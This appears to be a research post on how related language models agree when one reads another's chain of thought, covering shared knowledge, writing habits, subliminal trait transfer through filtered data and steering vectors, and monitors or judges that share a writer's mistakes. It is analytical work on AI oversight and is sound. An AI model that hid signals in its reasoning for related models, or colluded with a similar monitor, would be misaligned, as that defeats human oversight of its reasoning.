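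The post also suggests that models trained to imitate another model's outputs may generally have weaker answer preferences of their own. If so, the 1.5B model would follow traces from any writer. The experiment can't rule this out because it has only one writer, and the relatedness formula needs traces from both families. It would help to test the same two readers on Qwen3 traces, using questions that Qwen3 answers inconsistently. If the gap reversed, relatedness would be a good explanation, but if the DeepSeek model still followed the traces more, the gap would reflect that model's general tendency to follow traces.

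Measurement errors are probably too small to explain the gap. The script discarded 6.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers and 5.4% of the DeepSeek model's because it couldn't parse them. Qwen3-1.7B often put its answer in a typeset box, which the script didn't recognize. On the three worst-affected problems, boxed answers matched the hint only 2 points more often than the answers the script could parse.

### Models with a common ancestor

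Models with different names can be related. DeepSeek released smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and those with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters started out as Qwen2.5 models. The DeepSeek models in *CoT-X* come in these four sizes, so the paper's two families are almost certainly an older and a newer generation of Qwen, with the older one retrained by DeepSeek.

The same is true of the blog post. Its smaller DeepSeek model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the post notes that Qwen3-1.7B uses a tokenizer from the same family. All three of its models therefore have Qwen origins. The 17-point gap is between a close relative and a more distant one, and a model with no Qwen ancestry might have been less influenced by the traces.

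This affects how much we can learn about different models from the main studies. Four of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested (NRR, OpenThinker, QwQ and DAPO) appear to derive from Qwen, while gpt-oss-20b does not. Six of the ten possible pairs therefore consist of two Qwen-based models. This means the rise in agreement they found with shared traces comes largely from related pairs, unless the unrelated pairs agreed just as often.

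The accuracy figures for the medical calculations give some reason to think that relatedness mattered little. With the answer sentences deleted, QwQ's traces brought the other three Qwen-based models to an average of 36%, while traces from gpt-oss-20b, an unrelated model, brought the same three to 38%. DAPO's traces brought its three relatives to 37%, as did gpt-oss-20b's.

These averages hide differences between readers. NRR did better with traces from its relatives QwQ and DAPO than with those from gpt-oss-20b, while OpenThinker did best with gpt-oss-20b's. With only 100 problems, these differences may be due to chance. gpt-oss-20b was also slightly more accurate with its own traces than QwQ or DAPO were with theirs, which could obscure a small advantage for the related writers.

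Related models did not follow poor traces more closely either. NRR's traces lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 21 points, but lowered the accuracy of NRR's relatives, QwQ and DAPO, by only 6 and 4. If related models were much more likely to adopt a writer's answers, QwQ and DAPO should have lost the most accuracy. However, accuracy doesn't show whether gpt-oss-20b repeated NRR's mistakes or made new ones after reading an unfamiliar kind of text, so these results are better evidence of how much the traces harmed each reader's accuracy than of how often the reader agreed with NRR.

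### Why stable rankings don't settle the question

Roytburg and colleagues' rankings are stable across three small readers, Phi-3-Mini, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-3-7B. This stability is the best evidence that relatedness matters little, but it doesn't show whether a related reader would give the same rankings, because none of the 12 writers belongs to the same family as any of the three readers.

A rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If a related reader scored 20 points higher with every writer, the ranking would be identical and the correlation would be 1. The correlation can also stay high when only some writers get a boost. Suppose four related writers rank fourth to seventh with an unrelated reader. With a related reader, each moves up two places, and the writers that were second and third drop to sixth and seventh. Despite this substantial bias, the correlation between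 the two rankings is still 0.83.

Roytburg and colleagues found what they describe as a modest bias toward related models when they used Qwen2.5-14B as the reader instead of Phi-3-Mini. On 151 MATH problems, the two readers' rankings had a correlation of 0.83, but the four writers that the researchers classed as Qwen-based moved up two places on average with the Qwen reader. The change of reader raised first-order transfer utility by 33.2 points for those four writers and by 24.2 for the other eight. On GPQA, the increases were 17.0 and 13.3 points, and the Qwen-based writers gained one place. On the LSAT questions, they gained half a place. The differences on MATH and GPQA were statistically significant (*p* = 0.008 and 0.028).

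The 9-point difference on MATH may partly reflect how much room the writers had to improve. With Phi-3-Mini, the best writer's utility was already 75%, so it could gain at most 25 points, less than the Qwen-based writers gained on average. On the full MATH set, none of the top three writers were Qwen-based. A ceiling can narrow the gaps between scores, but it wouldn't by itself move the Qwen-based writers ahead of the others, so the change in rank suggests a real bias.

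Roytburg and colleagues may also have misclassified OpenReasoning-32B. They count it among the eight other writers, but it appears to be a Qwen2.5 model that Nvidia trained further. It already ranked near the top with other readers, so it probably gained less than the Qwen-based writers did, and reclassifying it would narrow the gap somewhat.

Whether the related reader changes the order more than an unrelated one depends on the task. On MATH, Qwen2.5-14B's ranking was further from Phi-3-Mini's than Llama-3.3-70B's was, but on GPQA both had a correlation of 0.81 with Phi-3-Mini's. So a related reader is probably usable for finding out which of several writers spells out more, but its score could be several points too high as an estimate of how often a typical reader can recover the answer from a given trace.

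### Readers that took no part in training

A writer could also learn to produce text that suits only one reader. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Allspark*, trained a writer alongside one partner, then replaced that partner with models that were not used in the training. If the writer had learned only habits that help related models, unrelated partners should gain little from its text.

The writer was Inkling-Small, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, and its partner was a fixed copy of itself. The two took turns adding passages to a shared chain of thought, and the partner gave the final answer. Training rewarded the writer when that answer was correct. The researchers then replaced the copy with each of three stronger models: Inkling, from the same family, and Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, from other developers. The models use different tokenizers, so they exchanged passages as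 plain text.

Each combination made three attempts at each of 96 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids. Inkling's best score rose from 78.1% alone to 81.6% with the trained writer. Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 points. Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points with a medium amount of reasoning and 5.2 with its full amount. Both unrelated models therefore gained more than Inkling, the related one.

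This is good evidence that the benefit isn't confined to one family, but the gains can't be compared fairly between families because Inkling's comparison uses the best result from several reasoning settings, while the other two models' comparisons each use a single setting. The partner also writes part of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a reader can recover an answer from a finished trace.

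A smaller experiment by Liang and colleagues shows that the training matters even within a family. Qwen3-4B working alone scored 96.9% on mathematics and 81.2% on logic questions. When it took turns with an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, a weaker model, its accuracy fell to 93.0% and 79.7%. With a trained Qwen3-1.7B, the scores were 96.1% and 82.8%. Each set has only 128 questions, so the pair with the trained model got one fewer mathematics question and two more logic questions right than Qwen3-4B did alone. The weaker model's text did not help without training, even though the models are related, and training did little more than remove the harm.

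In the combined runs, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also had an advantage unrelated to the writer's text. The software closed the reasoning and asked for an answer, even if the models had reached the length limit. When either model worked alone, it had to stop reasoning and answer without this prompt, and a run that never did so would count as a failure. Running each model alone with the same forced ending would show how much of its gain came from reading the other model's reasoning.

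## How shared data, conventions and weights can raise agreement

Related models can agree because they learned the same facts and mistakes, learned to write in the same way, or started from the same weights. An experimenter needs a different control for each cause. Shared data also affects otherwise unrelated models, since most large models learn from much the same public text.

### Filling gaps with the same knowledge

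Suppose a trace about a stone dropped from a bridge reads "The fall takes two seconds, so use the usual value for gravity," but doesn't give that value. A reader that learned 9.8 metres per second squared answers 19.6 metres, while one that learned to round the value to 10 answers 20. If the writer's answer was 19.6, the first reader agrees with it, but the 9.8 came from that reader's training data and not from the trace.

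Filling a gap in the trace does little harm when the value filled in is right, and people do the same. But two models can also have learned the same error, in which case the reader model fills the gap with the writer model's mistake. A monitor that does this will find nothing wrong with the trace.

### Mistakes that models share without a trace

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake when neither has seen the other's reasoning. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

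This weakens the argument that a reader which repeats a writer's mistake must have taken it from the trace. Aggarwal and colleagues call such agreement "unlikely by chance". Suppose the writer gets 100 four-option questions wrong, and the reader, working alone, gets 70 of the same questions wrong. At the average agreement rate of 60%, the reader would give the writer's wrong answer on 42 of them without seeing any trace. If it chose among the wrong options at random, it would do so on only about 23. The overlap may be much smaller for numerical answers, because there are many more ways to get a calculation wrong.

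Choosing a reader from another company removes only a small part of this overlap. On the larger set of models, a shared developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. On the four-option questions, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, with two models matching about 13.5 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Models from different companies may also have a connection that their names don't reveal. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

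These figures don't show that shared training data caused the shared mistakes, because the researchers did not vary the training data. Models can also make the same mistake because some wrong options are tempting to almost anyone. Errors in the answer key would also add to the count, since two models that both gave the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake. Accurate models would do this more often, which could explain part of the trend with accuracy. For a transplant experiment, though, the cause matters less than the size of the overlap, because a reader that would have chosen the same option anyway didn't need the trace.

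### Adjusting similarity for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduce a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) that allows for this. Let *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) be the probabilities that two models give to option *o*, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities they give to the correct option. Let *m* be the average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1). Then:

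- Observed agreement: *O* = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) × *p*₂(*o*)
- Expected agreement: *E* = *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × *m*
- CAPA = (*O* − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for models that agree this much and positive for models that agree more. If a model gives an answer without probabilities, that answer counts as having a probability of 1.

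Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and give the same answer on 80% of them. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or about 65%, so CAPA is 0.42. If both models were only 50% accurate and still agreed on 80% of questions, expected agreement would be 33% and CAPA would be 0.70. The second pair has much more in common, although the raw agreement is the same.

The formula has the same form as normalised gain but uses a calculated baseline instead of a measured one, so CAPA is a poor substitute for running the reader without a trace. If a trace raised agreement in the first pair from 80% to 90%, an experimenter who used the calculated 65% as the baseline would attribute a 25-point gain to the trace when it had added only 10 points. CAPA is more useful before the experiment, for finding a reader whose unaided answers have little in common with the writer's.

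Models that make different mistakes from one another may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. All the questions were multiple choice, and the comparison doesn't establish a cause.

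Similarity also affects how one model responds to another's answers. In another experiment, nine models judged free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). For all nine judges, scores rose with CAPA even after the researchers controlled for the evaluated model's accuracy. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that mistake as correct. Similarly, a reader in a transplant experiment can accept an answer in a trace because it already prefers that answer.

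### Newly written questions

More specifically, both models may have seen the benchmark questions and answers during training. To test this, Aggarwal and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was neither a writer nor a reader in their study, generate 250 new questions in the style of each benchmark. They gave it 10 to 15 of the original questions as examples. For the two mathematics sets, they built the problems around South Asian names and things, which are less common in English training text.

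| Benchmark | Agreement on original questions (%) | Agreement on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| SVAMP | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| ARC | 81.9 | 85.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5 | 83.1 |

Agreement rose slightly on all four, whereas it should have fallen if it had depended on memorized answers. This is good evidence that high agreement doesn't require either model to have seen the question before. However, the new questions may be easier, so memorization could still have affected the original scores. Llama3.1-70B answered every new SVAMP-style question correctly without a trace. The researchers did not match the two sets for difficulty and describe the test as a "trend check".

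Most of the knowledge that two models share still applies to new questions. A word problem about rickshaws may need the same two operations as one about buses, and two models that learned the same misconception about magnets will apply it to a new question about magnets. New questions don't rule out copying either, since the reader model can copy an answer stated in the chain of thought just as easily.

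An experimenter could prevent gap-filling by making the answer depend on a fact that only the writer receives. Suppose both models get the question "Maya buys 4 flims of pencils and gives 5 pencils away. How many does she have left?", but only the writer's prompt explains that a flim holds 7 pencils. The writer answers 23. The reader didn't learn about flims in training, so without a lucky guess, it can reach 23 only if the trace contains the 7 or a result calculated from it. The experimenter would still have to remove the stated answer from the trace, and the reader would still need ordinary arithmetic.

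### Habits of writing

Models also learn conventions for writing out reasoning. Suppose a trace for the original pencil problem reads "That leaves 21. Wait, four sixes." A reader trained on traces in which "Wait" usually introduces a correction may discard the 21, redo the multiplication and answer 19. A reader without that training may take 21 as the result. The first reader has learned what usually follows "Wait" in such traces, and isn't necessarily better at arithmetic.

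Reasoning models have recognizable habits. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) collected 24,444 traces from 12 open-weight models on science, mathematics and coding problems. For each pair of models, an annotating model read two traces of the same problem and described the features that differed. It then looked for those features in other traces, and a simple statistical classifier used them to predict which model wrote each one. Whenever the classifier failed, the annotating model proposed more features.

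The classifier was right 80% to 100% of the time for models that differed substantially in size, base model or speciality, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had different habits. Seed-Coder, which was trained to reason about code, wrote a Python function in 20% of its solutions to mathematics problems. On one coding test, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B were both about 98% accurate, but Qwen3-14B used more steps to simulate the code on examples, while QwQ-32B used more to analyse the inputs.

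Models with the same base, including QwQ-32B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, were harder to tell apart. But models in the same family can still write differently. The classifier could distinguish Qwen3-0.6B from Qwen3-32B 80% to 93% of the time, although the smaller model learned from the larger one. Bachmann and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B was also the reader that benefited most from Qwen3-32B's traces, so a reader can evidently benefit from a related model's text without writing in the same way.

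These results show that model families differ in style, but not that readers use the style to reach an answer. A classifier needs only one reliable difference, which may be irrelevant to the solution. On the hardest problems, a list of the strategies in a trace was not enough to identify the model, and the classifier also needed the frequency of each. Two models that use the same strategies at different frequencies could probably follow each other's reasoning quite easily.

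### Traces that help without being valid

A reasoning trace in a familiar format might help a model even when its content is wrong. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models trained from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded when the search reached each square and when it finished with it. Because the format was fixed, a program could check whether every step was valid, which is rarely possible with traces in ordinary language.

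Maze-solving models trained on correct traces did better than those trained on solutions alone, but they often wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct route. The researchers also trained models on traces swapped between mazes, so the steps had nothing to do with the problem. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning then improved the routes without consistently making the traces more valid.

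The result resembles the earlier one from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the related conceptual point that a model may use the words of a trace to store the state of a computation, whatever those words mean in English. It therefore distinguishes the tokens the model processes from the text a person reads.

Both results concern training, so they don't show how a reader would respond to another model's trace. Irrelevant text can't point to a particular wrong answer, so any increase in agreement would come mainly from the reader becoming more accurate on questions the writer got right. Giving the reader an unrelated trace from the same writer, one of the control inputs described earlier, would reveal this effect.

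Stock phrases also seem to contribute little in arithmetic compared with the intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from chains of thought and found little effect on performance. If the same is true when a model reads another model's chain of thought, related and unrelated readers should benefit about equally from a calculation, and any advantage from shared conventions should be larger where the argument depends on words.

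### Paraphrasing as a control

An experimenter can remove shared conventions by having a third model rewrite each trace in different words while keeping every number, claim and step. Related and unrelated readers then answer from both versions. Suppose related readers agree with the writer 80% of the time on the original traces and unrelated readers 70%. If agreement on the rewritten traces is 74% and 70%, the related readers' advantage has fallen from 10 points to 4, and the wording probably accounted for the other 6. If it is 74% and 64%, both groups have lost 6 points, and the more likely explanation is that the rewriting damaged the traces.

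Rewriting a trace may damage it. Chen and colleagues had small Qwen3 models summarize their own traces, edit the summaries to add or remove certain habits, expand them into full traces, and answer from the new text. The edits raised accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA by 3.3% to 5.7% for three of the four models. But Qwen3-1.7B did significantly worse when it summarized and expanded a trace without any edits, and even with the edits it stayed below its original accuracy. An experimenter who tested only that model on rewritten traces might have concluded that it depended on the original wording, when the rewriting may have lost something it needed. Paraphrasing each sentence changes a trace less than summarizing and expanding it, but a paraphrase of thousands of words can also lose a condition or a sign.

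A paraphrase can repair or add a step. A script can check that the numbers in the two versions match, but not whether the connections between them are still the same. The paraphrasing model also has its own style, so if it belongs to the same family as one of the readers, it may replace one shared style with another. Using two paraphrasers from different families would show whether this matters.

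Even a perfect paraphrase keeps the order of the ideas and the choice of steps. If two related models both omit a step because both can infer it without writing it out, the paraphrased trace will omit it too. Paraphrasing therefore tests for shared wording but leaves most of the effect of shared knowledge in place.

### What subliminal learning suggests about weights

Two models that start from the same weights are likely to represent words and concepts in similar ways. A phrase that makes one model more likely to give a particular answer might therefore have the same effect on the other, even if the phrase gives no reason for that answer.

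The best-known evidence that shared weights can matter in this way comes from training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues describe the original experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a student model on the rest, and the student came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and also observed it when the training data were code or chains of thought. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B among the models in which researchers have found it.

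Blank and colleagues use steering vectors to explain how a student model can pick up a preference for an animal from numbers that another model wrote. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt to love an animal acts much like such a vector, and that training on the numbers the prompted model writes teaches the student a similar one. The vector makes the model more likely to name the animal and also changes which numbers it writes, in a way that depends on the model's weights. A student with the same weights can learn the vector from those numbers, but a different model represents the trait differently, so it can learn much less from them.

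Later experiments complicate the claim that teacher and student must start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the starting weights and the training data separately. For the 160-million-parameter Pythia models, "same data" means the models saw the training text in the same order. For the OLMo models, which have about a billion parameters, it means they learned from the same collection of text. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every comparison student, and the median rise among those students.

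| Teacher and student share | Pythia: students (%) | Pythia: median rise (points) | OLMo: students (%) | OLMo: median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97 | 35.3 | 86 | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47 | 6.0 | 37 | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16 | 1.9 | 48 | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 | 37 | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, so transfer requires neither shared weights nor shared data. But it was far stronger within a single model than between any two different models. Shared starting weights had more effect than shared data in Pythia, and slightly less in OLMo. When students learned from the teacher's word probabilities rather than its numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

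*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is typically absent when training adjusts all of a model's weights, and can be strong when it adjusts only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect in Pythia with full training, so the pattern has exceptions.

Subliminal learning happens through training, not reading. The student models in Blank and colleagues' experiments were trained on 10,000 examples, which changed their weights. The reader model in a transplant experiment gets one chain of thought, and its weights stay fixed. Subliminal learning shows that a model's text can carry information about its internal state that related models are better able to pick up, but it doesn't show that a related model would pick it up from a single reading or change its answer as a result.

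One of Blank and colleagues' measurements is closer to reading because it involves no training. They added a steering vector for a trait to a model and checked whether this made text from a model with the same trait easier to predict. It did so most reliably when the same model wrote and predicted the text. A vector from OLMo-3-7B made numbers written by Qwen2.5-7B harder to predict. But the researchers added the trait to the predicting model themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether an ordinary reader would gain the trait from the text alone.

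In principle, a passage could mean something to related models that other readers would miss, and a high score from a related model would not reveal this.

If readers respond to such signals, paraphrasing might remove them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that paraphrasing the training data, or shuffling the numbers in it, destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues found a partial exception in Pythia, where random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so some of the signal doesn't depend on order.

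Using a reader with a different base model controls for shared weights, but it usually changes the training data too, and often the conventions. A cleaner control would be a second version of the reader, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Few such models exist, and their starting weights need to be checked. Tang and colleagues found that the published Pythia variants that should have had different starting weights did not, and they had to train new ones.

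### Crossing base models with training traces

Existing models make it possible to partly separate the effect of sharing a base model from the effect of training on the same model's outputs. DeepSeek trained both Qwen and Llama models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the versions without this training are also available. An experimenter could therefore compare four kinds of model, Qwen and Llama each with and without the training. They could use a large model of each kind as a writer and a smaller one as a reader, so that no model reads its own trace, and test all 16 combinations.

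Each writer then has one reader that shares both its base and its training, one that shares only its base, one that shares only its training, and one that shares neither. Two undistilled models count as having the same training because neither was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table identifies the four readers for one writer, the distilled Qwen model. The scores are invented and averaged over all four writers.

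| Shared with the writer | Reader, if the writer is a distilled Qwen model | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base and training | Distilled Qwen | 78 |
| Base only | Undistilled Qwen | 70 |
| Training only | Distilled Llama | 75 |
| Neither | Undistilled Llama | 68 |

The two effects are:

- Same base = ½ × [(78 − 75) + (70 − 68)] = 2.5 points
- Same training = ½ × [(78 − 70) + (75 − 68)] = 7.5 points

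Every writer and every reader appears exactly once in each row's average, so differences in skill cancel out, as they do in the relatedness formula. In this example, learning from the same traces has three times the effect of sharing a base model.

The design does not separate weights from pretraining data, because two Qwen models with the same base share both. Giving the writer facts that the reader can't know would reduce the contribution of shared data. If the 2.5 points remained, shared weights would be a more plausible explanation. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces learns facts and methods as well as phrases, so the 7.5 points could come from shared knowledge or shared wording. Repeating the experiment with paraphrased traces would show how much depends on the wording.

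The readers should also have similar accuracy without a trace. Distilled models are much better at mathematics than their undistilled counterparts, so they have less room to improve, and the averages cancel a difference in skill only if that difference adds the same amount in every row. The experimenter could choose questions on which all four readers score about the same unaided, using separate runs from those that measure the baseline. Otherwise the selection will favour questions on which a weak reader got lucky, and that reader's true baseline will be lower than it appears. Two readers can also have equal accuracy while one repeats more of the writer's mistakes, so the experimenter still needs to measure each reader's unaided agreement with each writer.

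None of the transplant studies described so far reports this comparison. The models in *CoT-X* all appear to descend from Qwen, so it has no second base model to compare. Tang and colleagues' experiment varies starting weights and data separately, as this comparison requires, but it measures what students learn in training, and its models are too small to write or follow a long chain of thought.
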